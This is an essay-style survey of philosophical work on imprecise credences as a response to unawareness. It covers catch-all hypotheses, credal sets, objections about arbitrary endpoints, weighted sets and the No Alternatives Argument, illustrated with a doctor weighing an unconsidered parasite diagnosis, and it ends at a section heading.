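# Imprecise credences as a response to unawareness

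## Unawareness, the catch-all and sets of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a range of values instead of the single number used in standard probability theory. For example, someone might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 20 to 50 per cent and decline to narrow it further. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have developed the idea for many purposes, one of which is to deal with unawareness, where a reasoner has not thought of every relevant possibility. Such a reasoner must decide how much belief to give a hypothesis they have just thought of, and perhaps how much to reserve for hypotheses they have not thought of. Any exact figure can seem falsely precise, so one response is to use a range.

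Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with a fever. She gives a viral cause a credence (a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1) of 0.6 and a bacterial cause a credence of 0.4. Then it occurs to her that the patient may have a parasite, which she had not considered. She does not feel able to give this possibility a single number, so she settles on the interval from 0.05 to 0.4. This example illustrates most of the difficulties of the subject.

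### Unawareness and uncertainty

The doctor was at first uncertain whether the cause was a virus or a bacterium, but she was not uncertain about a parasite, because she had not thought of one. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, says that an agent who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it obtains, while an unaware agent does not have the event in mind. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, adds unawareness to an older distinction in economics between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, people know the possibilities and can assign probabilities to them. Under ambiguity, they know the possibilities but struggle to assign probabilities. Under unawareness, some of the possibilities do not occur to them.

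Unawareness is different from a credence of zero, even though the doctor's 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 and leave nothing for a parasite. Someone who gives the parasite zero has considered it and is certain that there isn't one, whereas the unaware doctor has no opinion about either "there is a parasite" or "there is no parasite". Holliday's model captures this with a symmetry axiom, on which an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on evidence, also applies differently to the two cases. It keeps a credence of zero at zero whatever the evidence, so a doctor who had ruled the parasite out could never raise that credence. A doctor who had never thought of the parasite needs a starting credence, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

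The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), use "unawareness" broadly. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision in front of her without further reflection or evidence. A doctor who learned about the parasite at medical school but forgot it on a busy afternoon is therefore unaware of it, and so were the officials who didn't consider climate change when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904. This seems reasonable for a theory of decisions, since the possibility is missing from the deliberation either way. But it groups together people with very different resources. Unlike a doctor facing a new pathogen, the forgetful doctor can look up how common the parasite is as soon as she remembers it.

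### Two ways for awareness to grow

Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a possibility one had not considered. When the doctor thinks of the parasite, she adds a possibility that is incompatible with everything on her list, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. If she had instead realised that a bacterial infection might or might not be resistant to the usual antibiotic, she would have split an old possibility into finer ones, which they call refinement.

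*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) gives an example in which you are deciding whether to go to the cinema. You know that the film will be French or German and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If you realise that the language may be easy or hard to follow, the four become eight. If you instead realise that the film may be a drama, the four become six, and the two new ones lie outside everything you had considered. You can also realise both at once.

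After a refinement, the doctor can leave "bacterial" at 0.4 and divide that 0.4 between the two strains, if she sees no reason to do otherwise. After an expansion, she can't keep all her old credences, because they already sum to 1 and any credence she gives to the parasite must be taken from them.

### The catch-all

If the doctor's list had included a third entry, "something else", it would already have covered the parasite, and thinking of the parasite would only have split that entry in two. Philosophers call such an entry a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the hypotheses one has conceived is true.

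De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the view that in all awareness growth the space of possibilities stays fixed and the person becomes better able to tell its regions apart. On this view, the doctor's original numbers were either a mistake, because they left no probability for the catch-all, or shorthand for her credences on the assumption that the cause was viral or bacterial.

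Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model. They argue that to understand "everything else", the doctor would have to grasp some universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can name, and by hypothesis she can't. They also want a theory that covers people who are unaware of their own unawareness and keep no catch-all. But they accept a more modest "subjective" version, which stands for whatever the agent thinks she might have left out and cannot specify. So on either account a thoughtful doctor may write "something else" on her list. The dispute is over whether every rational agent must do so and what the entry means.

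Several philosophers have held that there is no principled way to decide how much credence the catch-all should get, because nobody can work out how well an unformulated hypothesis fits the evidence. De Canson replies that one can have evidence about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Someone about to unwrap a book may have thought only of novels and poetry, but if they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they may reasonably conclude that it is probably neither. A physicist who considers how many past theories have failed may be confident that the true theory is one that nobody has yet formulated. These examples show that evidence can bear on a catch-all, but they only support judging it probable, without giving the probability a number. De Canson suggests in a footnote that an imprecise probability may be worth exploring for this purpose.

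Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model a decision maker who expects discoveries that she cannot yet describe. In their example, each of two drugs can succeed or fail, which gives four possible states. Adding "none of the above" as a third result for each drug, to cover unforeseen side effects, makes nine. In their model, a discovery can raise or lower the decision maker's sense of ignorance. Mapping a new region left explorers with less of the Earth to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised questions that no one could have asked before. Discovering the parasite could likewise reassure the doctor that her list is now complete or make her wonder what else she has missed.

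There is a limit to what she can know about this. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, gives a short proof. Write Ω for the set of all states of the world and KE for the event that the agent knows E. Rathke makes two assumptions:

- Knowledge is true, so KE lies within E.
- Knowledge respects implication, so if E lies within F, then KE lies within KF.

Let ¬KΩ be the event that something escapes the doctor, and K¬KΩ the event that she knows this. By the truth assumption, K¬KΩ lies within ¬KΩ. Since ¬KΩ lies within Ω, the implication assumption places K¬KΩ within KΩ as well. Nothing can lie within both KΩ and its complement, so K¬KΩ is empty, and there is no state in which she knows that something escapes her now. Rathke adds that introspection also reveals no gap when nothing is missing, and concludes that she cannot know that her knowledge is complete either. Learning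 of a new event tells her only that her knowledge used to be incomplete. These results concern knowledge rather than credence, so the doctor can still be nearly sure that her list has gaps. But, as Schipper points out, she cannot know, of any specific possibility, that she is unaware of it.

### Credences, credal sets and intervals

A probability function assigns every proposition a number from 0 to 1. It assigns 1 to whatever is certain, and when A and B exclude each other, it assigns "A or B" the sum of their numbers. The standard Bayesian agent has one such function, while an agent with imprecise credences has a set of them, which Isaac Levi named a credal set and others call a representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each hold complete and precise opinions, and which as a whole represents one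 person's beliefs.

The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (If the set has infinitely many functions, these may be limits that no function reaches.) The credal interval runs from the lower probability to the upper. The upper probability of a proposition equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. The doctor's interval for a parasite is 0.05 to 0.4, so her interval for "no parasite" is 0.6 to 0.95.

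Intervals are useful summaries of a set of probability functions, but they omit some information. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. But every function in the set gives "black or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, because a higher probability for black means an equally lower one for yellow. This can't be inferred from the two intervals alone.

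In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) distinguishes two readings of an interval credence. On the reading he defends, the agent may know her own mind perfectly well, and her state of belief permits more than one probability function for weighing up her options. On the other, which he calls the "black box" reading, she has a single probability function, and the credal set is a list of guesses about what it is. The doctor's real credence in the parasite might be 0.17, for example, though she can't quite make it out. Levi used "imprecise" for the black box reading and "indeterminate" for his own, but later writers have mostly used "imprecise" for both.

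Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows that the readings have different consequences. Many people prefer $100 if the ball is red to $100 if it is black, but also prefer $100 if it is black or yellow to $100 if it is red or yellow. No single probability function supports both preferences, because the red bet is better only if red is likelier than black, and adding yellow to both bets can't reverse that. So if the box contains one function, anyone who chooses this way is making a mistake, whichever function it is. On Levi's reading, each choice is best under some permitted function, so both can be rational. But the choices don't prove that people have credal sets. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attribute them to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has an edge.

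### Ties and incomparable options

An agent with a set of functions may find neither of two options better without finding them equally good. Suppose that the doctor values money in proportion to its amount, and that she calls one option better than another only when its expected value is higher on every function in her set. She can choose between $20 for certain and a bet that pays $100 if the patient has a parasite. The expected value of the bet is $5 at one end of her interval and $40 at the other, so she finds neither option better. If she found them equally good, raising the cash to $21 would make it the better option, just as $51 for certain is better than a bet of $100 on a fair coin. But she still finds neither option better at $21, or at any higher amount below $40.

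This small-improvement test also shows how a tie and incomparability can differ in behaviour. A person with a tie will switch for a dollar, but a person with incomparable options need not. This answers the behaviourist objection that people who face two options end up taking one, which reveals a preference or a tie, so "incomparable" describes nothing.

Options with overlapping ranges of expected value can still be comparable, because they have to be compared under each probability function separately. The parasite bet with a dollar added has expected values from $6 to $41, which overlap almost entirely with the original range of $5 to $40, but the improved bet has a higher expected value under every function in the set.

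### What the doctor has to settle

The doctor could have assigned the parasite a single probability of 0.15, so she needs a reason to use an interval at all. She also needs a reason to choose 0.05 to 0.4 rather than, say, 0.02 to 0.6, since each endpoint may be as arbitrary as the single number she was trying to avoid.

She must also revise her old credences. If the three causes now exhaust her list, her credences in the viral and bacterial causes must sum to between 0.6 and 0.95, and she needs some way to divide that total between them. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged, would keep their ratio at three to two. She may also wonder whether the three causes should exhaust the list, since she believed a minute ago that two causes did.

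The doctor still has to prescribe something. Suppose each cause has its own drug and the patient can take only one. The parasite is an unlikely cause at a probability of 0.05, but at 0.4 it is the most likely of the three, because the virus drops to 0.36 if the virus and the bacterium keep their old ratio. Different functions in her set may therefore make different drugs the best choice, and theorists disagree about which decision rule she should follow when that happens.

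The doctor might also plan ahead. A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible observation, such as "treat for the parasite if the blood test is positive, and for a virus if it is negative". An agent chooses a policy updatelessly if she picks the one that is best by her prior, the credences she holds before observing anything, and then carries it out without re-evaluating it after each observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the idea to Wei Dai. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that comparing whole policies is not enough, because an agent who compares them using credences already updated on the observation loses the intended effect. Choosing updatelessly makes no difference to a doctor with a single prior if nobody reacts to her plans, because the plan that looks best before the test still looks best after it.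 It matters when others can foresee the policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she scores −1. If her policy is to dare regardless, the opponent swerves and she scores 0. If Alice re-evaluated after seeing the opponent dare, she would swerve to avoid a crash worth −10, and the opponent would know this. Macé and colleagues then suppose that Alice has never thought of a crazy opponent who dares whatever she does, and ask what she should do with her policy once that possibility occurs to her.

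## The case for a set of probabilities and the objection that its endpoints are arbitrary

The doctor used a range for the parasite because no single number seemed justified. Three premises spell out her reasoning:

1. Her evidence, together with the principles by which she weighs evidence, does not fix one number for a hypothesis she has only just conceived.
2. If her evidence and principles do not fix a number, any number she picks is arbitrary.
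3. Beliefs should not be arbitrary.

If all of this is true, she should not have a single credence in the parasite. To conclude that she should have a set of probability functions, we need the further premise that she can escape the arbitrariness by keeping every function her evidence and principles leave open. The objection about endpoints challenges this premise.

The claim that evidence fixes no single probability is most plausible when the evidence is thin or strange. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues against sets of probabilities but borrows a good example of their appeal from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing obviously favours 0.44 over 0.21 or 0.78 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. The doctor is in much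 the same position if she has no figures on parasites in her area and doesn't know where the patient has travelled. She may have a hunch of about 0.15. But DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, which concerns the large-scale effects of altruistic choices, argues that a hunch can't break the tie, because it is one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest.

This complaint is about justification, so it fits Levi's reading of an interval credence rather than the "black box" one. Levi says that someone may refuse to name a number after coolly judging that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

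The philosopher James Joyce adds that assigning a single probability can commit people to surprisingly specific opinions. If you spread your credence evenly over all the biases a coin might have, every total from 0 to 100 heads in 100 tosses is equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. You would therefore have to prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to a $100 bet on rolling a one, and Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence about such a coin could support this preference. In such cases, he advises people to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all (quoted in Elga, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*).

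In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton points out that nobody gives the chance of rain as 0.50496847, and concludes that the only remaining question is how imprecise to be. People can still disagree widely about that, since someone who rejects eight decimal places can insist on "roughly 0.15", which is far narrower than 0.05 to 0.4.

### Why indifference does not supply a number

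According to the principle of indifference, anyone who has a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, and no reason to believe one more than another, should give them all the same credence. The doctor has reasons to think a virus likelier than a bacterium, so she can apply the principle only to whatever lies outside those two. Suppose that she had kept a credence of 0.3 for the catch-all, "something else". Her answer for the parasite then depends on how she divides it:

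| How she divides "something else" | Credence in a parasite |
|---|---|
| A parasite; anything else | 0.15 |
| A parasite; a fungus; anything else | 0.10 |
| Infections and other illnesses, then infections into parasites and the rest | 0.075 |
| A parasite; a fungus; an autoimmune disease; a drug reaction; a cancer; anything else | 0.05 |

She learns nothing about parasites in moving from one row to the next. She also had to get the 0.3 from somewhere.

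The principle has the same problem outside medicine. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance of a side under half a metre is 1/2, but if all face areas are equally likely, it is 1/4. Defenders of indifference can reply that some descriptions are more basic than others, and that the principle applies to those. This reply works for a die, because anyone can count its six faces. It is much harder to apply to a catch-all, because the doctor would have to know what it contains before she could find its natural divisions.

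She also cannot get a single number by taking the midpoint of her interval, because the midpoint depends on whether she uses probabilities or odds. The midpoint of 0.05 and 0.4 is 0.225. In odds, the same interval runs from 1:19 to 2:3, and its midpoint corresponds to a probability of about 0.26.

### The case for keeping one number

De Canson, who argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth, denies that catch-alls are especially hard to assign a probability. Suppose a physicist tells a layperson that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, and that the truth may be neither. The layperson understands the two named theories no better than "neither". A familiar hypothesis can even be harder to assign a probability than a catch-all. With the wrapped book, it may be easier to judge how likely "neither a novel nor poetry" is than how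 likely "a novel" is. So if difficulty in finding a number were a reason to abandon the standard theory for catch-alls, it would also be a reason to abandon it for much of what Bayesians study.

This seems right. If so, the argument from arbitrariness applies to the parasite because the doctor's evidence is thin, and it would apply equally to a disease she had known about for years if her evidence about that disease were just as thin. But it doesn't justify using single numbers in either case. De Canson notes that several critics of catch-alls defend imprecise probabilities elsewhere as a response to severe uncertainty, and finds it curious that they don't use them for catch-alls.

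The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also hold that unawareness is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty. As DiGiovanni reports their view, people in both cases lack information about the possible consequences but can still make trade-offs between them. DiGiovanni replies that people can say precisely which outcomes they are trading off under uncertainty, but not under unawareness. For someone who cares impartially about everything that will ever happen, the value of an action depends on fine details of outcomes that they can describe only coarsely, so the action's precise expected value isn't well defined.

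The reply is stronger for that person than for the doctor. She has not thought of every cause, but she can state her goal, the patient's recovery, quite precisely. In her case the defence has to rely on DiGiovanni's other point, that even where a precise value can be defined, there is no reason to pick it over many others. DiGiovanni also insists that lacking such a reason is different from finding it uncomfortable or difficult to commit to a number, which is how some critics explain the appeal of imprecision.

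Carr answers a related complaint, that a single number implies information the person doesn't have. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads, and so does someone who knows nothing about its bias and spreads their credence evenly over the possibilities. After three heads in a row, the first person stays at 0.5, while the second moves to 0.8. The second person's ignorance shows up in how easily their credence changes and in their other beliefs, such as their doubts about the coin's true bias. Carr thinks a similar reply works for Joyce's bet, since a person can have a credence of 17/101 while doubting that the evidence supports it.

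Carr also questions whether an imprecise requirement calls for an imprecise belief. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers tomorrow, and your trousers are a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I must pay you in an indeterminate way, perhaps by hiding £100 near you. Likewise, the evidence may leave it indeterminate which single credence the doctor should have, without requiring her to have an imprecise one. But Carr deliberately doesn't specify which credence that would be, so the doctor would still have to pick one without a reason.

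In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield ask whether someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to move between a set of probability functions and one of its members without new evidence. They assess beliefs by the guesses those beliefs permit when a person has to choose between answers. A guess is permissible unless another answer is more probable on every function in the set.

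Suppose that your credence in rain is 0.4 and you have to guess either "rain" or "a fair coin will land heads". You should guess heads. If you loosened your credence to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, you would also be free to guess rain, which you now think is less likely than heads, so you have a reason not to loosen it. Loosening is called "dilating" here, though the word has a different meaning in the literature on learning. There is no such reason against narrowing the set to a single member. Every guess that member permits was already permissible under the whole set, so on at least one function in the set, narrowing isn't expected to make your guesses worse. By this standard, the doctor may settle on 0.15 without any reason for choosing that number.

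The result casts doubt on the premise that beliefs should not be arbitrary, since a concern for truth doesn't seem to support that premise here. Builes and colleagues expect many readers to find this unintuitive. They allow that ambiguity-averse people, who prefer bets with known probabilities, could have a practical reason to keep the set. The result doesn't help in choosing endpoints, because the paper doesn't address moves from one set to another.

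### Why 0.05 to 0.4 and not 0.06 to 0.39?

Carr states the endpoint objection most fully. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too unspecific to favour any one number, how can it be specific enough to favour the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001? Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, asks the same about the chance that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. Is the top of your interval 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121? Using a set with gaps in it doesn't help, because the set would still have exact upper and lower limits.

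The choice of endpoints can affect what the doctor prefers. Suppose she can have either her $100 bet on a parasite or $39.50 for certain. With an interval of 0.05 to 0.4, she finds neither option better. If the interval ends at 0.39 instead, the cash is better on every function in her set.

She could say that both intervals are permissible and that she needs no reason to choose one over the other. Carr replies that someone with a single probability can say the same about 0.15 and 0.16, which removes the motive for using a set. There would also have to be a boundary between permissible and impermissible intervals, and it would be just as hard to say where that boundary lies.

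She could also avoid choosing endpoints by using the whole range from 0 to 1, but if she did this whenever she didn't know the objective chances, nearly all of her uncertain credences would run from 0 to 1. She could no longer say, for instance, that a fever is likelier to come from a virus than from a rare poison. As Carr says, people can surely be more confident of one hypothesis than another without knowing any chances.

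### Arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary models

A more promising reply is that the endpoints are arbitrary only as part of the mathematical representation of the beliefs. A doctor whose credence is exactly 0.15 has a more precise belief than her evidence or her principles support. A doctor who uses an interval may have beliefs that are no more definite than her evidence and have no sharp boundaries. She makes an arbitrary choice only when she writes them down as 0.05 to 0.4, because the notation requires exact endpoints.

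It is hard to say what counts as support. The doctor is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow partly because she prefers simple hypotheses to complicated ones, a principle she accepts but cannot prove. Her hunch about the parasite also rests on her judgement, and similar hunches may have served her well before, so it seems to have the same kind of support, only much weaker. It is unclear what non-arbitrary standard would let her rely on the principle but not the hunch. If there is none, her belief is arbitrary again, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much justification is enough.

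A defender can answer that people have only reflection to go on when they choose their basic principles, whereas a hunch about parasites deserves weight only if there is reason to think such hunches are reliable. This answer works well for a doctor who has never seen a parasitic infection but less well for one who has treated fevers for thirty years, and many doctors fall between the two. So the reply doesn't entirely remove arbitrariness from belief.

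Still, a set can leave less to arbitrary choice than a number does. Suppose that reasonable single credences in the parasite run from 0.02 to 0.6, and that reasonable intervals start between 0.02 and 0.15 and end between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose someone then offers the doctor cash in place of the $100 bet. If she uses a single number, her preference at any offer between $2 and $60 depends on which number she happened to pick. If she uses an interval, her preference depends on her choice of endpoints only for offers between $2 and $15 and between $30 and $60. For offers from $15 to $30, neither option is better on any reasonable interval.

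This gain depends on how much the reasonable intervals overlap. If one could start at 0.35 and another could end at 0.3, no offer in the middle would get the same verdict under all of them.

### Vague boundaries

The word "tall" is useful even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest, and credal intervals may be useful in the same way. According to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness, a vague sentence is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, and indeterminate if true on some and false on others. The functions in the doctor's set would then be the acceptable ways of making her state of mind precise. She is determinately more confident that a coin with a 0.5 chance of heads will land heads than that the patient has a parasite. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, it is indeterminate whether she is more confident of heads or of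 the parasite. Rinard (2015) builds an account of permissible choice on this reading in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*.

However, supervaluationism does not get rid of the endpoints, as Rinard herself argues in the 2017 paper. There is still a sharp line at 0.4 between the coins that determinately beat the parasite and those for which it is indeterminate whether they do. One could add borderline cases of being borderline, and borderline cases of those, or replace truth and falsity with degrees of truth. Rinard finds that each version still has a sharp line between the claims that are as true as possible and the claims that are not.

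Rinard's solution is to deny that any interval is the uniquely accurate one. An interval of 0.05 to 0.4 would mean only that the doctor is more confident of a parasite than of anything she gives a credence below 0.05, and less confident of it than of anything she gives a credence above 0.4. It would leave open everything in between. The interval from 0.02 to 0.6 would then be accurate too, though less informative, and there need be no fact about which accurate interval is the narrowest. This answers the question "why not 0.06 to 0.39?", but Rinard has to give up the law of classical logic that every claim is either true or not true.

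Rinard's reading raises a further problem for anyone who wants the interval to express suspended judgement. On this reading, 0.05 to 0.4 also accurately describes someone whose credence is exactly 0.17. So the interval alone no longer shows that two options are incomparable for the doctor, or even that her credence is imprecise. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) takes the related view that credences are often vague, and that precise and imprecise probabilities represent two aspects of them.

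A vague boundary can still separate clear cases. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story written in reply to DiGiovanni, follows passengers past a series of choices that become steadily harder to judge. The first is declining to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity. Later choices include stopping a hostile superintelligent AI and then persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. One passenger gets off well before the realistic choices but admits that her exact stop is a bit arbitrary. DiGiovanni proposes that people should get off, meaning stop comparing actions, once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That criterion seems sensible, but two people who accept it could still stop at different points.

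### Weighted sets

A set either includes a function or excludes it, which is part of the problem. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, therefore give each function a weight between 0 and 1, with the highest weight set at 1. When evidence arrives, they condition each function on it by Bayes' rule. They then multiply each function's old weight by the probability the function had given the evidence, and rescale the weights so that the highest is 1 again.

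Their example is a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes that falls down some stairs. Either one cupcake is broken or ten are, depending on the height of the stairs, and both hypotheses start with a weight of 1. A passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the second hypothesis falls to about 0.39. An ordinary set of probability functions would still contain both, without showing that one had become less credible.

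The same method can replace endpoints with a gradual decline in weight. The doctor starts by giving every possible rate of parasites among patients like hers a weight of 1, and then learns that 3 of 10 such patients had one. A rate of 0.3 keeps its weight, while a rate of 0.4 drops to about 0.81, a rate of 0.6 to about 0.16 and a rate of 0.05 to about 0.04. She doesn't have to decide where an interval ends. To get an ordinary interval back, she would need a cut-off, and her choice would affect which rates the interval includes. A rate of 0.6, for example, would be included with a cut-off of 0.1 but not with one of 0.2. Halpern and Leung criticise an earlier method by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider for relying on a cut-off.

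Carr argues that weights turn the imprecise theory back into a precise one. If a function's weight measures how well the function fits the evidence, then the weight is just the person's credence that this function is the rational one to have. The person can average the functions by their weights and act on the result, like any other Bayesian. Halpern and Leung don't seem forced to accept this. Their weights need not behave like probabilities, since infinitely many functions can all have a weight of 1. And instead of averaging the functions, they multiply each option's expected regret under a function by that function's weight, and choose the option for which the largest of these products is smallest. Carr also grants that weighted sets may differ fundamentally from precise credences.

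But the weights do restart the regress when a hypothesis is new. The doctor could derive her weights from the evidence because she had records of ten patients and could treat the rate of parasites as stable, an assumption Halpern and Leung say their method requires. When a hypothesis has only just occurred to her, she may have no records. Without them, if she gives every rate a weight of 1, she is back to the range from 0 to 1. If she gives some rates less weight, she must say why a rate of 0.6 should get a weight of 0.16 and not 0.2.

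### What survives of the objection

The strong form of the objection, that a set is just as arbitrary as a single number, fails wherever the reasonable intervals overlap enough to give the same answer for some choices. A weaker form still holds, based on the premise that beliefs should not be arbitrary. If this means that no arbitrariness is acceptable, it rules out exact sets as well as exact numbers. If it means only that beliefs should be as little arbitrary as possible, it favours the range from 0 to 1, which requires no choice of endpoints. To use a narrower range, the doctor has to accept some arbitrariness in return for using what she knows, and none of the replies determines exactly how much.

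So she can defend being imprecise about the parasite, but not choosing 0.05 to 0.4 over every slightly different interval. She should therefore put little trust in a preference that depends on the exact endpoints, such as her preference about the $39.50. If no reasonable interval goes above 0.6, she can safely prefer $70 to the bet.

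## How wide the interval for an unconceived or new hypothesis should be

The doctor can call some intervals reasonable only if she has grounds for ruling others out. She needs such grounds for "something else", the catch-all on her list, and again for the parasite once she thinks of it. The parasite is easier because she can look up how, and how often, parasites cause fevers, which she can't do for "something else".

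### Two missing numbers

To apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis, the doctor needs its prior probability and its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Both are hard to state for a catch-all. In a 1962 discussion among statisticians, reprinted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), Leonard Savage said that the prior of "something else" was usually very small, but admitted that its likelihood was "particularly vague". George Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". When Dennis Lindley suggested calling the prior ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1 and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance".

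The philosopher Abner Shimony advised against assigning the catch-all a number, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New theory about old evidence*. Wesley Salmon, one of the critics whom de Canson answers, thought it hopeless to estimate the likelihood of the evidence given the catch-all. The catch-all includes future scientific discoveries, some of which would make the present evidence certain, so estimating this likelihood requires guessing how science will develop.

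People can avoid both numbers by comparing only the hypotheses they know. In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five are positive. She thinks each dish has a 0.01 chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. Five positives are therefore over three million times more likely if the kitchen is careless, and she can calculate this without a catch-all. But even in a careless kitchen, their probability is only 0.00032, so she starts to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive. If she had given contamination a prior of 0.001 and split the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, its probability would now be 0.86.

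The catch-all can matter even when its prior is small. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, describe an urn for which a hypothesis with a prior of about 1 in 67 million becomes almost certain after a single draw. They conclude that ignoring unknown theories is safe only if one of the known theories in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if it is certain that no unknown theory makes it very probable. A doctor whose patient has an ordinary fever and an ordinary blood test can usually rely on the first condition. If the blood test is bizarre, she can't, and the prior she gives the catch-all starts to matter.

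### The full range and the record of past surprises

Wenmackers and Romeijn allow the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", any prior strictly between 0 and 1. The doctor needs no evidence to adopt this interval, and it commits her only to being open-minded. But if the probability of "something else" may be close to 1, then the probabilities of a virus and a bacterium may both be close to 0. She can still say that a virus is likelier than a bacterium, but not that either is at all likely. Such a wide interval can also lead to belief inertia, where no ordinary evidence narrows it.

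A record of past surprises can raise the lower bound. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists adopted some of the missed theories. He inferred that today's fundamental theories probably have such rivals too. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains why this threatens reasoning by elimination. Someone who has ruled out every known theory but one can't be very confident in the survivor if it probably has an equally plausible rival that nobody has thought of.

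Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that the surviving theory has an unconceived rival that is at least as plausible. If it does, the surviving theory's probability is at most 0.5, because the two theories can't both be true. Its overall probability is therefore at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which leaves at least 0.4 for the catch-all.

But the 80 per cent has to come from history, and it is hard to say which episodes to include. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that the argument concerns "relevant" alternatives but that nobody has defined relevance precisely. The doctor is better placed, because her hospital can count how often the final diagnosis was missing from the first list of causes. If that happened with 30 patients out of 200, 0.15 is a sensible starting point, and formal methods can turn such counts into intervals. But the count leaves out patients whose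 true illness nobody ever identified.

### When a long search finds no rivals

A failed search for alternatives to a theory can lower the upper bound. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, consider scientists who have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Their failure suggests that few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the less likely the scientists are to have settled on the wrong theory. So the failure supports the theory, even though the theory doesn't predict the failure.

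The paper proves that the failure raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it fits all past and future observations, under five assumptions:

- If you already know how many alternatives exist, the failed search tells you nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- More alternatives never make failure likelier, and more difficulty never makes it less likely.
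- More alternatives never make it likelier that the theory is adequate.
- For at least one pair of numbers that you consider possible, the smaller number makes adequacy likelier and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure likelier.

The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as you aren't certain that there are. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without the second assumption.

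However, the theorem doesn't determine how much support the theory gains. Suppose that a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several, and that its probability of being adequate is 0.9 if it has none and 0.3 if it has several. Its overall probability of being adequate is then 0.6. A search for alternatives is certain to fail if there are none. If the problem is easy, so that the search would fail with probability 0.2 even if there were several, its failure raises the probability that the theory is adequate to 0.8. If the problem is so hard that the search would fail with probability 0.9, that probability rises only to about 0.62. For someone whose credal set includes both views of the difficulty, the probability that the theory is inadequate was 0.4 and now runs from 0.2 to 0.38, so its upper bound is only slightly lower than before.

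Dawid and colleagues accept that the failure to find alternatives may support "this problem is too hard for us" more than it supports the theory. They suggest estimating the number of alternatives from how similar theories in the same research programme have fared, since repeated successful predictions would be surprising if there were many rivals. Tushar Menon objected that the argument is significant only if the priors are tuned implausibly. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) replies that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful field. Even if he is right, the argument is weakest in new fields, which have no such successes.

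### Known mechanisms and past success

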